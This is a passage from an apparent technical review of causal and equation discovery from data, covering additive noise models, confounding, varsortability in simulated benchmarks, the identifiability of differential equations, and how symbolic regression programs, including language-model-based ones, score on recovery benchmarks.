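This saving requires a code suited to uniform noise. Ordinary least-squares regression corresponds to a code for Gaussian noise, whose length depends only on the product of the variances. The variances are 1/3 and 1/3 in the true direction and 2/3 and 1/6 in the reverse, so the product is 1/9 both times. The same tie occurs for every linear relationship between two variables. A score that combines squared error with the number of terms, as many scores for sparse regression do, therefore can't reveal the direction even when the data are sufficient to determine it.

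Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, developed the most general version of the argument. They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Their algorithmic Markov condition holds that, given the shortest description of an object's direct causes, knowing about things it does not affect gives no further help in describing it. They apply the same idea to probability distributions. If X causes Y, then up to a constant

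K(P(X, Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y | X))

This means that the distribution of the cause and the mechanism that turns it into the effect contain no information about each other.

In their main example, X is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and Y = μ + λX + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The distribution of Y is therefore a mixture of two Gaussians, one for each value of X, which form separate humps if they are far enough apart. If X is the cause, its distribution requires no parameters and the mechanism that produces Y requires three, μ, λ and σ. If Y is the cause, its distribution already requires all three. The mechanism is then an S-shaped curve that gives the probability that X is 1 for each value of Y, and describing it separately requires μ again and λ/σ². This curve has to match the position and width of the humps exactly, since otherwise the values of Y for each X would not be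 Gaussian. The match would be an unexplained coincidence if Y caused X, whereas it follows automatically from the equation if X is the cause.

Janzing and Schölkopf prove the algorithmic Markov condition for any system in which simple programs compute each object from its causes and an independent input. They assume without proof, as a first principle, that separate mechanisms are independent. This assumption is plausible for the weather stations, since the heights at which people build them have little to do with the physics of cooling air. It is less plausible when someone has adjusted the cause to suit the mechanism. For example, a doctor who knows how patients respond to a drug may choose doses near the steepest part of the response curve. The doses then contain information about the mechanism, even though they are the cause.

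No algorithm can compute K in general, and equalities between complexities hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. For a formula of a dozen symbols, that constant could easily exceed the difference in complexity between the two causal directions. Practical methods replace K with the length of a code for a particular family of curves and noise distributions. Researchers have also looked for causes using Bayesian symbolic regression, which weighs formulas by fit and complexity.

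### When the assumptions fail

A hidden common cause can lead to different results. Suppose that X = Z + U and Y = Z + V, where Z, U and V are independent and uniform. Whether we predict Y from X or X from Y, the residual depends on the input, so both models fail and the analyst can correctly infer that something is missing. If Z, U and V are Gaussian, both models pass.

The third result is the most misleading. Suppose a barometer reading is air pressure plus a tiny error, and wind speed is a curved function of air pressure plus noise. The reading nearly equals the pressure, so the residuals from predicting wind speed with the reading look independent of the reading. The analyst would accept "the barometer reading causes the wind" and reject the reverse. Hoyer and colleagues' data on abalone, a shellfish, have this structure. The number of rings in the shell passed as a cause of its length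 (p = 0.19), and the reverse failed. They interpret this as age causing length, since rings indicate age. The rings themselves do not cause length, because carving an extra ring into a shell would not make it longer.

Whether the analyst gets a warning of a hidden common cause also depends on the method. Stienstra's working paper *One Ruler* (2026) simulated 500 pairs of variables with a direct effect and 500 related only through a hidden common cause. One method sorts the Y values by X, takes the differences between neighbours and measures how far a standard file compressor can shrink them, then does the same with X and Y swapped. Its preference for one direction was about one-sixth as strong in the confounded pairs. For SLOPE, which compares directions by the description length of a regression curve and its residuals, confidence was slightly higher in the confounded pairs than in the direct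 ones.

Measurement error can reverse the conclusion. Suppose X causes Y, with Y = X exactly, but an instrument records X with an independent error M. The recorded value is X + M, which equals Y + M, so the data exactly fit an additive noise model with Y as the cause. If Y also has independent noise with the same distribution as M, the recorded X and Y are symmetrical and no method can distinguish them.

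Selecting cases by a collider can also mislead these methods. If X and Y are related only because of the selection, a method that must name a cause will still pick one of them.

The noise may also have the wrong form. If the noise multiplies the effect of X instead of adding to it, an additive noise model may fail in both directions until the analyst takes logarithms. If the noise is nearly Gaussian, the data give LiNGAM little evidence of direction. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, simulated networks of 50 variables with 1,000 records each and found that DirectLiNGAM, a later version of the method, became much less accurate as the noise approached a Gaussian distribution. They know of no theory for calculating how many records a given departure from Gaussian noise requires.

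Even when exactly one direction passes, it may be the wrong one. Y could cause X through a complicated mechanism that happens to produce data fitting an additive noise model from X to Y. Mooij and colleagues say this is unlikely and treat the principle as an empirical assumption, a special case of Occam's razor. Only real data can show whether such coincidences are rare in practice.

### Results on real pairs

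Mooij and colleagues assembled the Tübingen cause-effect pairs to test methods that infer the direction of cause. Their version had 100 pairs of variables, such as altitude and temperature, from 37 datasets, and they used knowledge of the subject to justify the direction of each pair. They gave less weight to pairs from the same dataset. The additive noise method of Hoyer and colleagues got 63% right, give or take 10 points, where guessing would get 50%. A score based on message length, a close relative of minimum description length, did hardly better than chance. Because they had compared 37 methods, Mooij and colleagues estimated that they would need about 120 independent pairs for an accuracy of 65% to be statistically significant, and they had the equivalent of 37.

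The collection has since grown to 108 pairs and, according to *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025), is still the only widely accepted real dataset for the problem. Stienstra (2026) and *FoundCause* (2026) both re-evaluate and compare many methods. *FoundCause* also introduces a pretrained neural network for causal discovery.

| Method | Basis | Weighted accuracy, Stienstra | Weighted accuracy, *FoundCause* |
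|---|---|---|---|
| SLOPE | Description length of a regression | 77.2% | – |
| File compressor | Compressed size of sorted data | 74.7% | – |
| RECI | Size of regression errors | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| SLOPPY | Regression with a complexity penalty | – | 69.8% |
| FoundCause | Pretrained neural network | – | 68.4% |
| DirectLiNGAM | Linear equations, non-Gaussian noise | – | 49.8% |

The best methods based on simplicity find the direction of cause more often than guessing would, but DirectLiNGAM, which assumes linear equations, the kind people find easiest to read, does not. The neural network had the highest unweighted accuracy in its comparison, 76.5%, so a model doesn't have to be readable to find the direction.

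These figures depend heavily on the protocol. RECI's accuracy differs by seven points between the two studies, although both used 102 pairs. SLOPE's published accuracy was 82.4%, but Stienstra traced this to leaving out pairs the method had left undecided. *Causal Discovery via Quantile Partial Effect* (2025) removed nine pairs with discrete values and warns that its baseline results may be lower than in earlier papers as a result. In *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025), two versions of the same test scored 66.3% and 54.1% on 98 pairs. The pairs the test left undecided tended to be close to linear, as the theory predicts.

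Some of the success may have little to do with mechanisms. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026), whose description-length method beat most of 17 others, notes that the Tübingen causes are more often discrete than the effects. Stienstra tested the compressor on noise-free, reversible curves, where it should have had no preference, but it was right 78% of the time for one S-shaped curve and never for a cubic. Stienstra concludes that the score partly reflects how rounding interacts with the shape of the curve, and calls the method an empirical heuristic.

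Each pair also has a known causal direction, so the 75% accuracy applies only when the analyst already knows that one variable causes the other. The pairs don't test whether a correlation is causal at all, the problem that most often worries people who read regressions.

### When variance gives away the answer

For networks of many variables, researchers rely mostly on simulated data, where they know the true diagram. In such data, squared error can seem to reveal the direction of cause even in the linear Gaussian case, where both directions fit equally well. In the first example of this section, X has variance 1 and Y has variance 2. A model with X as the cause leaves all of X and the noise in Y unexplained, for a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2. A model with Y as the cause has a total of 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, so choosing the smaller total gives the right direction. But if someone records X in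 units a tenth of the size, its variance becomes 100, the totals become 101 and 52, and the same rule gives the wrong direction.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that this quirk makes many benchmarks easy. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a causal diagram without loops.) To simulate data, programmers usually draw the strength of each arrow at random and add fresh noise to every variable, so variance tends to build up from causes to effects. Varsortability is the share of directed paths whose last variable has a higher variance than the first. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 is chance level. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in their linear simulations.

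They then built a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by variance and uses the lasso to regress each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two prominent methods that learn the whole diagram by continuous optimisation. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, the naive method did no better than a random order, and NOTEARS did far worse than before. Real measurements of proteins in cells had a varsortability of only 0.57.

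*Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization* (2023) disputes part of this explanation. Its experiments suggest that varsortability may not dominate the optimisation in NOTEARS and GOLEM, at least in the settings it studied. The dispute is about how those methods succeed, so a benchmark on which sorting by variance works equally well is still poor evidence that they can find causes in real data.

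Rescaling does not solve the problem either. Reisach, Tami and colleagues (2023), in *A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order*, found that in common simulations the share of a variable's variance explained by the other variables also tends to rise from causes to effects. Changing units does not alter this share. When the pattern was strong, sorting variables by this share matched or beat established methods. The protein data had the pattern too, at 0.82 on the same scale from 0 to 1, but no method did well on them. The methods' average error scores ranged from 43.7 to 52.6, while a diagram with no arrows would score 53.

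Researchers have since designed simulations to avoid these patterns. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) draws the arrow strengths differently to reduce the second pattern, and *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) rescales each variable as the simulation generates it. Kugler and colleagues found that rescaling also confines the arrows to strengths at which dependencies between variables come closer to cancelling out, which makes it harder for methods that rely on those dependencies to recover the diagram. They conjecture that designers can move such artefacts around but never eliminate them.

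They also question whether sortability should count as an artefact. *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024) found both high and low sortability in real data from river flows and a laboratory device with known causes. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) takes these opposite extremes as a sign that the simulated pattern is unrealistic. Kugler and colleagues regard sortability as an untestable assumption that may suit some applications. The field's usual assumption, faithfulness, is also untestable. It requires that the data contain no independences beyond those the diagram implies, so the effects of two causal paths cannot cancel exactly.

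### How much simplicity buys

If all the assumptions hold, including the absence of hidden common causes, selection and feedback, the regression in the accepted direction gives the size of the effect as well as its direction. But the analyst has to examine the residuals and the distribution of the supposed cause, since a shorter or more accurate formula is not enough. The analyst also has to use knowledge from outside the data to defend the assumptions about the form of the noise, the accuracy of the measurements and the independence of cause and mechanism.

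Hidden common causes matter most. Suppose they alone account for half of the related pairs of variables in some field, and a direct effect accounts for the other half. A method that must always name one variable as the cause, and is right about 75% of the pairs with a direct effect, will be right about only 37.5% of all pairs.

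## When observed motion determines a differential equation

Pairs such as altitude and temperature carry no record of time. When data follow a system as it moves, an analyst can instead fit a differential equation, which gives the rate at which each variable changes as a function of the current values. A standard model of rabbits and wolves has one such equation for each species:

rabbits′ = rabbits × (a − b × wolves)

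wolves′ = −wolves × (c − d × rabbits)

The prime stands for the rate of change over time, and a, b, c and d are positive constants. Equations like these look causal because the present state is on the right and what happens next is on the left. They also offer an obvious way to model interventions. If wardens hold the number of wolves at 20 by shooting some and releasing others, the second line becomes wolves′ = 0 with a starting value of 20, and the first line stays the same.

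### From motion to resting states

Mooij, Janzing and Schölkopf (2013), in *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, connect this recipe to the structural causal models used for systems without a time dimension. One of their examples is a row of weights joined by springs. Suppose two weights slide along a line between walls at 0 and 6, with three identical springs linking wall, weight, weight and wall. Friction eventually brings both weights to rest, each halfway between its neighbours:

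Q₁ = Q₂ / 2

Q₂ = (Q₁ + 6) / 2

The solution is Q₁ = 2 and Q₂ = 4. If someone clamps the second weight at 5, the first comes to rest at 2.5. If someone instead clamps the first at 3, the second comes to rest at 4.5. Rearranging the first line as Q₂ = 2Q₁ and using it to predict the second weight's position would wrongly give 6, because the first line describes the forces on the first weight, which the clamp overrides. In the equations of motion, the rate on the left shows which line an intervention replaces. At rest every rate is zero, so the analyst has to keep track of which equation belongs to which variable.

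Mooij and colleagues prove that the method works for any system that is stable enough. Roughly, the system must settle into a single resting state from any starting point, and must still do so when someone holds certain variables fixed. Intervening on the differential equations and letting the system settle then gives the same answer as deriving the structural equations first and intervening on those. Variables may affect each other in a loop, as the two weights do. The rabbits and wolves don't qualify, because their numbers cycle forever.

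The theorem assumes that the differential equations already describe the mechanism. Mooij and colleagues also warn that time order can't show whether the earlier of two variables causes the later one or both have a common cause. A fitted differential equation therefore needs further argument that it describes the mechanism.

### Sparse identification of dynamics

SINDy (Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics), which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz published in 2016, is a widely used method for finding short differential equations. It turns the search into a sparse regression:

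1. Record the variables at many moments.
2. Estimate each variable's rate of change at each moment, for example from the differences between neighbouring records.
3. Write down a library of candidate terms, such as 1, x, y, x², xy and y², and compute every term at every moment.
4. Regress each rate of change on all the candidate terms.
5. Set every coefficient below a chosen threshold to zero, refit the terms that remain, and repeat until the list stops changing.

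Suppose a cup of coffee is cooling, and let T be the difference between its temperature and the room's. With the library 1, T and T², the first regression might give T′ = 0.03 − 0.11T + 0.0002T². Removing terms whose coefficients are smaller than 0.05 in absolute value leaves only the T term, and refitting gives T′ = −0.10T.

The threshold applies to a term's coefficient, not its contribution. If the true law had an extra term of 0.002T², the method would delete it too, even though at 60 degrees above room temperature that term contributes 7.2 degrees a minute, more than the 6 from 0.10T. Analysts can avoid this by rescaling the terms before the regression.

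Step 2 is the most sensitive to noise. If each measurement has an error of about 0.001 and the records are 0.1 apart, the error is around 0.001/0.1 = 0.01 in a first derivative and around 0.001/0.1³ = 1 in a third. He, Liu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *IDENT Review* in which the true law is uₜ = −uuₓ, where uₜ is the rate of change of u over time and uₓ is its slope in space. From clean data, their method found uₜ = −0.99uuₓ. With 8% noise, it found uₜ = −0.59u², which is just as short but doesn't include the slope. When they smoothed the data first, it recovered the right term, with a coefficient of −0.92. The wrong equation fit badly when they ran it forward in time, which would have warned a careful analyst.

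### One wave and two laws

No such warning is available when two equations fit perfectly. The Korteweg–de Vries equation describes waves in shallow water:

uₜ = −6uuₓ − uₓₓₓ

Here u is the height of the water above its resting level and uₓₓₓ is the third derivative along the channel. One solution is a soliton, a single hump that travels without changing shape:

u = (c/2) sech²((√c/2)(x − ct))

The function sech² is a bell-shaped curve with a peak of 1, so a soliton with speed c has height c/2, and taller ones travel faster. But any shape that moves at speed c without changing also satisfies the one-way wave equation

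uₜ = −cuₓ

because the height at a fixed spot changes only as the slope passes by. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, take this example from earlier work by Samuel Rudy and colleagues. A perfect recording of one soliton fits both laws exactly. The one-way equation has one term and the Korteweg–de Vries equation has two, so a rule that prefers fewer terms picks the wrong law, however good the data are.

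For a soliton with speed 4, differentiating the formula shows that uₓₓₓ = 4uₓ − 6uuₓ at every place and time. The equation

uₜ = −4uₓ + k(4uₓ − 6uuₓ − uₓₓₓ)

therefore fits perfectly for every number k. Setting k to 0 gives the one-way equation, and setting it to 1 gives Korteweg–de Vries. A lasso-style penalty would compare the sums of the absolute coefficients, which are 4 and 7, and choose the one-way equation. For a soliton with speed 9 the sums are 9 and 7, so the same penalty would choose Korteweg–de Vries. It gets the right law only for waves faster than 7, and a change of units would move that cut-off.

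A better search algorithm does not help when more than one law fits the data. *Symbolic Recovery of PDEs from Measurement Data* (Morina, Scholl and Holler, 2026) proves that, in the limit of complete and noise-free measurements, its method recovers a law that fits and has the smallest penalty. The proof that the method recovers the true law also requires that law to be identifiable.

The two laws predict different speeds if someone makes a smaller wave in the same channel. For a soliton of height ½, Korteweg–de Vries gives a speed of 1, while the one-way equation fitted to the first wave still gives 4. A recording of the second wave can therefore distinguish the two laws. The one-way equation fits the first wave only as uₜ = −4uₓ and the second only as uₜ = −uₓ, while the Korteweg–de Vries equation fits both unchanged. It is the only equation with terms from the library uₓ, uuₓ and uₓₓₓ that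 fits both waves.

This depends on the library. If the analyst also allows division, the equation

uₜ = −2uuₓ − uₓ³/u²

fits single solitons of every speed, because each of them satisfies uₓ² = cu² − 2u³. It has two terms, like the true law, and needs no third derivative. To rule it out, the analyst would have to record water in some other shape, such as a lopsided hump.

### How much of the state space the data must cover

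Scholl and colleagues generalize this condition. If one equation fits the data, another also fits if and only if the difference between the two is zero at every combination of values in the data. So, in a class that contains the sums and differences of its functions, the equation is unique when only the zero function is zero on all the data. A richer class contains more functions that might be zero on the data, so uniqueness requires more of the data.

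| Allowed equations | Condition for a unique equation |
|---|---|
| Linear | No candidate term is a weighted sum of the others throughout the data (necessary and sufficient) |
| Polynomial or algebraic | No polynomial relation links the candidate terms throughout the data (necessary and sufficient) |
| Analytic | At some point in the data, the candidate terms vary independently of one another (sufficient) |
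| Continuous | The data come arbitrarily close to every possible combination of values (necessary and sufficient) |

Algebraic functions include fractions and roots of polynomials. Analytic functions, which equal their own Taylor series near every point, also include exponentials and sines.

Whether observed motion determines an equation depends on the class of equations allowed. Suppose a weight bouncing on a spring has position u = cos t, which fits uₜₜ = −u. No other linear equation in u and uₜ fits. But u² + uₜ² = 1 throughout the motion, so the nonlinear equation uₜₜ = −u(u² + uₜ²) fits equally well. If someone pulls the weight out to 2 and lets go, its initial acceleration is −2 under the first equation and −8 under the second. Observed motion determines even less if the law can be any continuous function. In that case, watching a cup of coffee cool from 60 degrees above room temperature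 to 20 gives no information about how hotter coffee cools.

In the spring example, u² + uₜ² is proportional to the energy, which stays constant. *When is a System Discoverable from Data?* (Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues, 2025) proves that a conserved quantity of this kind always prevents a single trajectory from determining the law among analytic functions. In the Lorenz system, a chaotic model with three variables, the trajectory by contrast winds through a set of dimension about 2.06. An analytic function that vanishes on a set this large must be zero everywhere, so one trajectory determines the law.

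An analytic law can be discovered without chaos, despite the subtitle of Shumaylov and colleagues' paper, "Discovery Requires Chaos". In one of their examples, the system spirals into a resting point, and a single trajectory still determines its law. They also show that an analyst who already knows a conservation law can sometimes use it to rule out competing equations. Most benchmarks for equation discovery use chaotic systems, and Shumaylov and colleagues suspect that this has hidden the problem of competing equations.

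### Linear systems observed once

The theory is most complete for linear systems, x′ = Ax, where x is a list of n variables and A is an n × n matrix. The entry in row i and column j of A gives the influence of variable j on the rate of change of variable i, so the nonzero entries define a causal diagram.

Pan and Bölcskei (2026), in *Recovering Governing Equations from Solution Data*, give a small example in which the diagram's numbers are impossible to recover. Both of these systems have x₁′ = x₁, but they differ in the second line:

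x₂′ = x₁ + x₂

x₂′ = 5x₁ + x₂

If x₁ starts at 0, it stays there, and x₂ grows the same way in both systems. The data contain no information about the effect of x₁ because x₁ never changes.

Shelby Stanhope and colleagues found the general rule in 2014. *Identifiability Analysis of Linear Ordinary Differential Equation Systems with a Single Trajectory* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) restates it: one trajectory determines A if and only if the trajectory does not lie inside a proper invariant subspace. A proper invariant subspace is a set smaller than the whole space, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the system never leaves once it is there. The line x₁ = 0 in the example is one, and two matrices can agree everywhere on that line but differ elsewhere.

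For some matrices A, no starting point produces a trajectory that determines A. If x₁′ = −x₁ and x₂′ = −x₂, the system moves in a straight line towards the origin from wherever it starts. From the point (1, 1), the two variables stay equal, so x₁′ = −x₂ fits just as well. A change of coordinates splits any linear system into separate pieces, called Jordan blocks, each with a growth rate, or eigenvalue. Stanhope and colleagues prove in a second theorem that no single trajectory can determine A if and only if two or more blocks share an eigenvalue.

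If all the entries of A are random draws from a continuous distribution, such a coincidence has probability zero, and so does starting exactly in an invariant subspace. Researchers often summarise this as "almost all linear systems are identifiable from one trajectory".

### Why sparse systems are harder

That summary assumes that every variable affects every other. People who want a readable model usually assume the opposite. Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, study random matrices in which each entry is zero with probability p and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution. They prove that no single trajectory can determine such a system with probability at least

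1 − (1 − pⁿ)ⁿ − npⁿ(1 − pⁿ)ⁿ⁻¹

The formula gives the probability that at least two rows of the matrix contain only zeros. With ten variables and p = 0.8, a given row is all zeros with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. The probability that no row is all zeros is 0.893¹⁰ ≈ 0.321, and that exactly one is all zeros is 10 × 0.107 × 0.893⁹ ≈ 0.386. That leaves about 0.29, so at least 29% of these systems are unidentifiable from any single trajectory, even with perfect data.

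A row of zeros means that the variable never changes. Suppose x₁ stays at 2, x₂ stays at 3 and x₃ rises by 12 every second. Then x₃′ = 6x₁ and x₃′ = 4x₂ both fit. Sparsity creates this ambiguity, and preferring sparse equations can't resolve it because each equation has a single term. An analyst who relies on the first equation would expect doubling x₁ to make x₃ rise faster, but if the second equation is the true one, doubling x₁ would have no effect on x₃.

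The probability rises steeply around p = 1 − ln(n)/n, which is about 0.77 for ten variables and 0.92 for fifty. As n grows, systems clearly above this threshold are almost always unidentifiable, and systems clearly below it almost never are in this sense. The threshold is very close to 1 for large networks, but real networks can be even sparser. Casolo and colleagues cite a poplar gene network with 1,690 genes, in which 99.7% of the possible links are absent, compared with a threshold of 99.6%. They also show that some systems are unidentifiable even when no row or column is entirely zero.

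Casolo and colleagues then tested SINDy and a linear neural network with a sparsity penalty on simulated systems with 3 to 50 variables. They kept only the fits that reproduced the observed trajectory well and checked whether each estimated matrix had zeros in the right places. For both methods, errors generally increased with the sparsity of the system. SINDy's errors fell again on very sparse systems with few variables, which they attribute to its threshold: a method that sets most coefficients to zero will be mostly right if most of them are zero.

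A system that is identifiable in theory can still be hard to identify from noisy measurements. In the example from Pan and Bölcskei, suppose x₁ starts at 0.001 instead of 0, and x₂ starts at 1. After one unit of time, the values of x₂ in the two systems differ by only 0.4%, so a measurement error of 1% would hide the difference. Qiu and colleagues found that almost every large random system is identifiable in the strict sense, but as the number of variables grows, almost every one also comes arbitrarily close to being unidentifiable.

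### Choosing the starting point

An experimenter who can choose where the system starts avoids these problems, as long as the system is linear, the instruments record every variable and the data have no noise. If x₁ starts at 1 and every other variable at 0, the initial rates of change are the first column of A. If x₂ starts at 1 and the rest at 0, they are the second column, and n such starts give the whole matrix. In the example above, starting at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 makes x₂ rise at a rate of 1 in one system and 5 in the other. Starting points that arise naturally also work, if there are n of them and none is a weighted sum of the others.

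Qiu and colleagues explain why this is often impossible in biology. Influenza changes the activity of thousands of a patient's genes, and researchers have no technology for setting all of those activities to chosen values. Many combinations of values are biologically impossible. Researchers also cannot restart the same patient from the same point, because an infection has lasting effects on the immune system.

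Pan and Bölcskei calculate how precisely trajectories from many starting points determine a law. They compare two differential equations by collecting all the trajectories each produces from a given set of starting points and finding the largest mismatch between the two collections. For linear systems, this mismatch is proportional to the difference between the matrices, up to constant factors, so if the collections agree to within 0.01, the matrices agree to within some multiple of 0.01. The guarantee is weaker for the much larger class of Lipschitz laws, whose rates can't change abruptly from one state to the next. There the mismatch may be as small as a multiple of the squared difference between the laws, so agreement to within 0.01 guarantees only that the laws agree to within some multiple of 0.1. These bounds require starting points throughout the region of interest. Two Lipschitz laws,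 for example, can be identical near the origin and very different further out.

The requirement to record every variable matters most for causal claims. Suppose a hidden variable z decays as z′ = −z and drives two others, x′ = −z and y′ = −z. If all three start at 1, they stay equal, and an analyst who records only x and y can fit y′ = −x perfectly. But x has no effect on y. If someone starts x at 5 instead, y falls exactly as before, and the fitted equation is wrong from the start. Without that experiment, the analyst has a one-term equation in which x wrongly appears as the cause of y. Casolo and colleagues leave partly observed systems out of their analysis because identification is then generally impossible without strong assumptions.

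### Noise and the limits of learning a formula

Noise makes ambiguity harder to detect. In a noise-free recording of one soliton, uₓ, uuₓ and uₓₓₓ satisfy an exact relation. Measurement errors break that relation, so the three terms look independent. Hauger, Scholl and Kutyniok (2024), in *Robust Identifiability for Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, developed tests that allow for noise and can be inconclusive. For linear equations, the tests recognised unique laws up to a noise level of about 10⁻¹, but recognised ambiguous ones only up to about 10⁻⁵, and real measurements are rarely that clean.

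Noise also limits which formulas anyone can learn, even when perfect data would leave only one candidate. *Bayesian symbolic regression* (Guimerà and Sales-Pardo, 2025) describes a 2023 result by Oscar Fajardo-Fontiveros, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and others. They assume that a formula m generated the data, with y = m(x) + Gaussian noise, and use the minimum description length rule to look for it. The rule compares the true formula with a trivial one, such as a constant, which takes almost no code to state but leaves more of the data unexplained.

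A rough calculation shows where the trivial formula wins. Let V be the variance of the true formula's output, σ² the variance of the noise and N the number of records. Measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), using the true formula instead of a constant shortens the code for the data by about

(N/2) × ln(1 + V/σ²)

Suppose the true formula and its parameters take 20 nats more to state than a constant. With 100 records, the true formula scores better than the constant only if ln(1 + V/σ²) is more than 0.4, so the standard deviation of the noise must be less than about 1.4 times that of the signal. With 1,000 records, it can be nearly five times that of the signal. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo conclude that when the noise is above the threshold, no algorithm can identify the true formula from observational data alone. Their argument relies on no method performing better on average than the Bayesian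 one, which is guaranteed when the prior probabilities it gives to formulas match how often those formulas occur.

Popular software can do much worse than this limit. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo generated data from a constant, 31, plus noise, and ran PySR, a common symbolic regression program, on them with its default settings. They tried three sample sizes and four noise levels, and in all twelve cases PySR returned a more complicated formula. By default, PySR picks the formula at which added complexity improves accuracy most sharply, so it can never pick the simplest formula on its list. Its formulas for y included x, although the two were unrelated. The Bayesian method chose a constant every time.

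When noise is well below the threshold, all the formulas with nearly the shortest description length resemble the true one. Near the threshold, they form a Rashomon set of very different formulas. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo say that this seems to be the norm in real datasets. They recommend averaging the predictions of many formulas, weighted by plausibility. Averaging is sensible for forecasting, but it gives up the single equation that made symbolic regression attractive to people who wanted an explanation.

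With enough data, the Bayesian method converges to one formula, provided the data came from a formula of the assumed kind. Confounded data can also satisfy this condition. In the earlier example with the unrecorded confounder Z, if all the variables are Gaussian, the method would converge to a slope of b + 1, although the causal effect is b.

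## Simulated tests of recovering known equations and known causes

In theory, only some formulas and causes can be learned from data. To test how well actual programs learn these, researchers generate data from a known equation and check whether a program finds it.

### How symbolic regression works

A symbolic regression program stores a formula as a tree. In the tree for 60 × exp(−0.1 × t), the top node is a multiplication sign with two branches. One branch is the number 60. The other starts with exp, which leads to a second multiplication sign, which branches into −0.1 and t. The tree has six nodes, and the program can alter the formula by changing a node or replacing a whole branch.

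The most prominent approach, genetic programming, imitates breeding:

1. Generate many random trees.
2. Fit the constants in each tree to the data.
3. Score each tree on its error and its size.
4. Make new trees by changing nodes in the best ones and swapping branches between them.
5. Repeat from step 2 until time runs out.

*ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) describes other programs that try every short formula. This soon becomes impractical because the number of formulas grows at least exponentially with the number of operators. Bayesian programs sample formulas according to their plausibility. Neural networks trained on many formulas and their data can propose a formula for new data almost at once.

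The score in step 3 is typically

average squared error + λ × size

where λ is the price of each node. Suppose a cup of coffee starts 60 degrees above room temperature and cools as 60 × exp(−0.1t), with t in minutes, and the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. After 20 minutes of frequent readings, the best formulas of four different shapes score as follows.

| Shape | Nodes | Average squared error |
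|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 210.9 |
| a + b × t | 5 | 13.1 |
| a + t × (b + c × t) | 9 | 0.60 |
| a × exp(b × t) | 6 | 0.25 |

If λ is 0.1, the exponential has the best score, 0.85, compared with 1.5 for the quadratic. If λ is 20, the straight line has the best score, although it is the wrong law. The programmer has to choose λ, and the data do not determine which value is right.

Step 2 can also go wrong. For a formula such as sin(ax), the error has many dips as a varies, and a fitting routine that starts near the wrong dip gives the right formula a bad score. *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in LLM-SR, a program in which a language model proposes the formulas. On average, 22% of the formulas that LLM-SR discarded would have beaten its best formula at the time if they had been fitted better.

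### How benchmarks score the results

Benchmarks use two main measures. Accuracy is how well the formula predicts new data, for example whether R² is above 0.999. Recovery is whether the program found the formula that generated the data.

Testing for recovery requires a rule for when two formulas count as the same. Kahlmeyer and colleagues accept any formula that differs from the true one only by an added constant or a constant factor. Under this rule, −4.9t² would count as a recovery of 4.9t², despite having the wrong sign. This should seldom matter, because a formula with the wrong factor would fit badly, but the measure still concerns the shape of a formula more than the size of an effect. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two formulas are equivalent, so the researchers compare them at 1,000 random points.

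In 2020, Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark compiled the first widely used collection of test equations, taking 119 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. SRBench (2021) added many more problems and compared a wide range of programs on them. Its problems and answers are public, which makes it hard to compare newer programs fairly. SRSD (2024) gave the variables in the Feynman formulas physically realistic ranges and included a version with irrelevant inputs. LLM-SRBench (2025) has about 240 problems designed for language models, which may have seen the famous formulas in training.

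ERBench's 1,000 test formulas are secret. Researchers download data, run their own programs and submit the resulting formulas, and the website returns only overall scores. Each download shuffles the problems and variables, and researchers can submit answers for it only once. Kahlmeyer and colleagues ran five symbolic regression programs with default settings, and linear regression for comparison. PySR, a genetic programming tool, recovered 29% of the formulas, and gplearn, an older one, recovered 5%. Operon, DSR and E2E recovered almost none.

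These results are for programs run with their default settings, and tuning might improve them. Formula length was the main obstacle for PySR. It recovered nearly all of the public Feynman formulas with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13.

Kahlmeyer and colleagues also measured partial success by how many parts the true formula and the program's answer share. If the true formula is (x + y) × z and the answer is (x + y) + z, they share four of six distinct parts (x, y, z and x + y), for a score of 0.67. PySR averaged 0.49. Linear regression, which can't recover any of these formulas, scored 0.25, better than Operon and E2E and close to DSR's 0.28. The more complicated programs often returned long formulas with many wrong parts.

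### Language models and agents

Kahlmeyer and colleagues did not test any program that uses a large language model, so their 29% does not establish the limit of what current AI can do. Language models bring scientific knowledge to the search, which makes them useful but also hard to test. *Deliberate Evolution* (2026) warns that good results on SRBench and SRSD may partly reflect memorization. LLM-SRBench addresses this by rewriting known equations in unfamiliar forms for some problems and combining known terms with invented ones for others.

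Recovery rates are much higher for familiar equations than for invented ones. *InsightSR* (2026), which guides its search with a 27-billion-parameter language model, recovered 95% of the Feynman formulas. On the invented equations in LLM-SRBench, Wang and colleagues found that LLM-SR with a much smaller model recovered 4% to 17%, depending on the scientific field. Their better method of fitting constants raised that range to 8% to 21%, and PySR with the same improvement recovered 2% to 29%. The models and search methods also differ, so memory of the familiar equations may explain only part of the gap.

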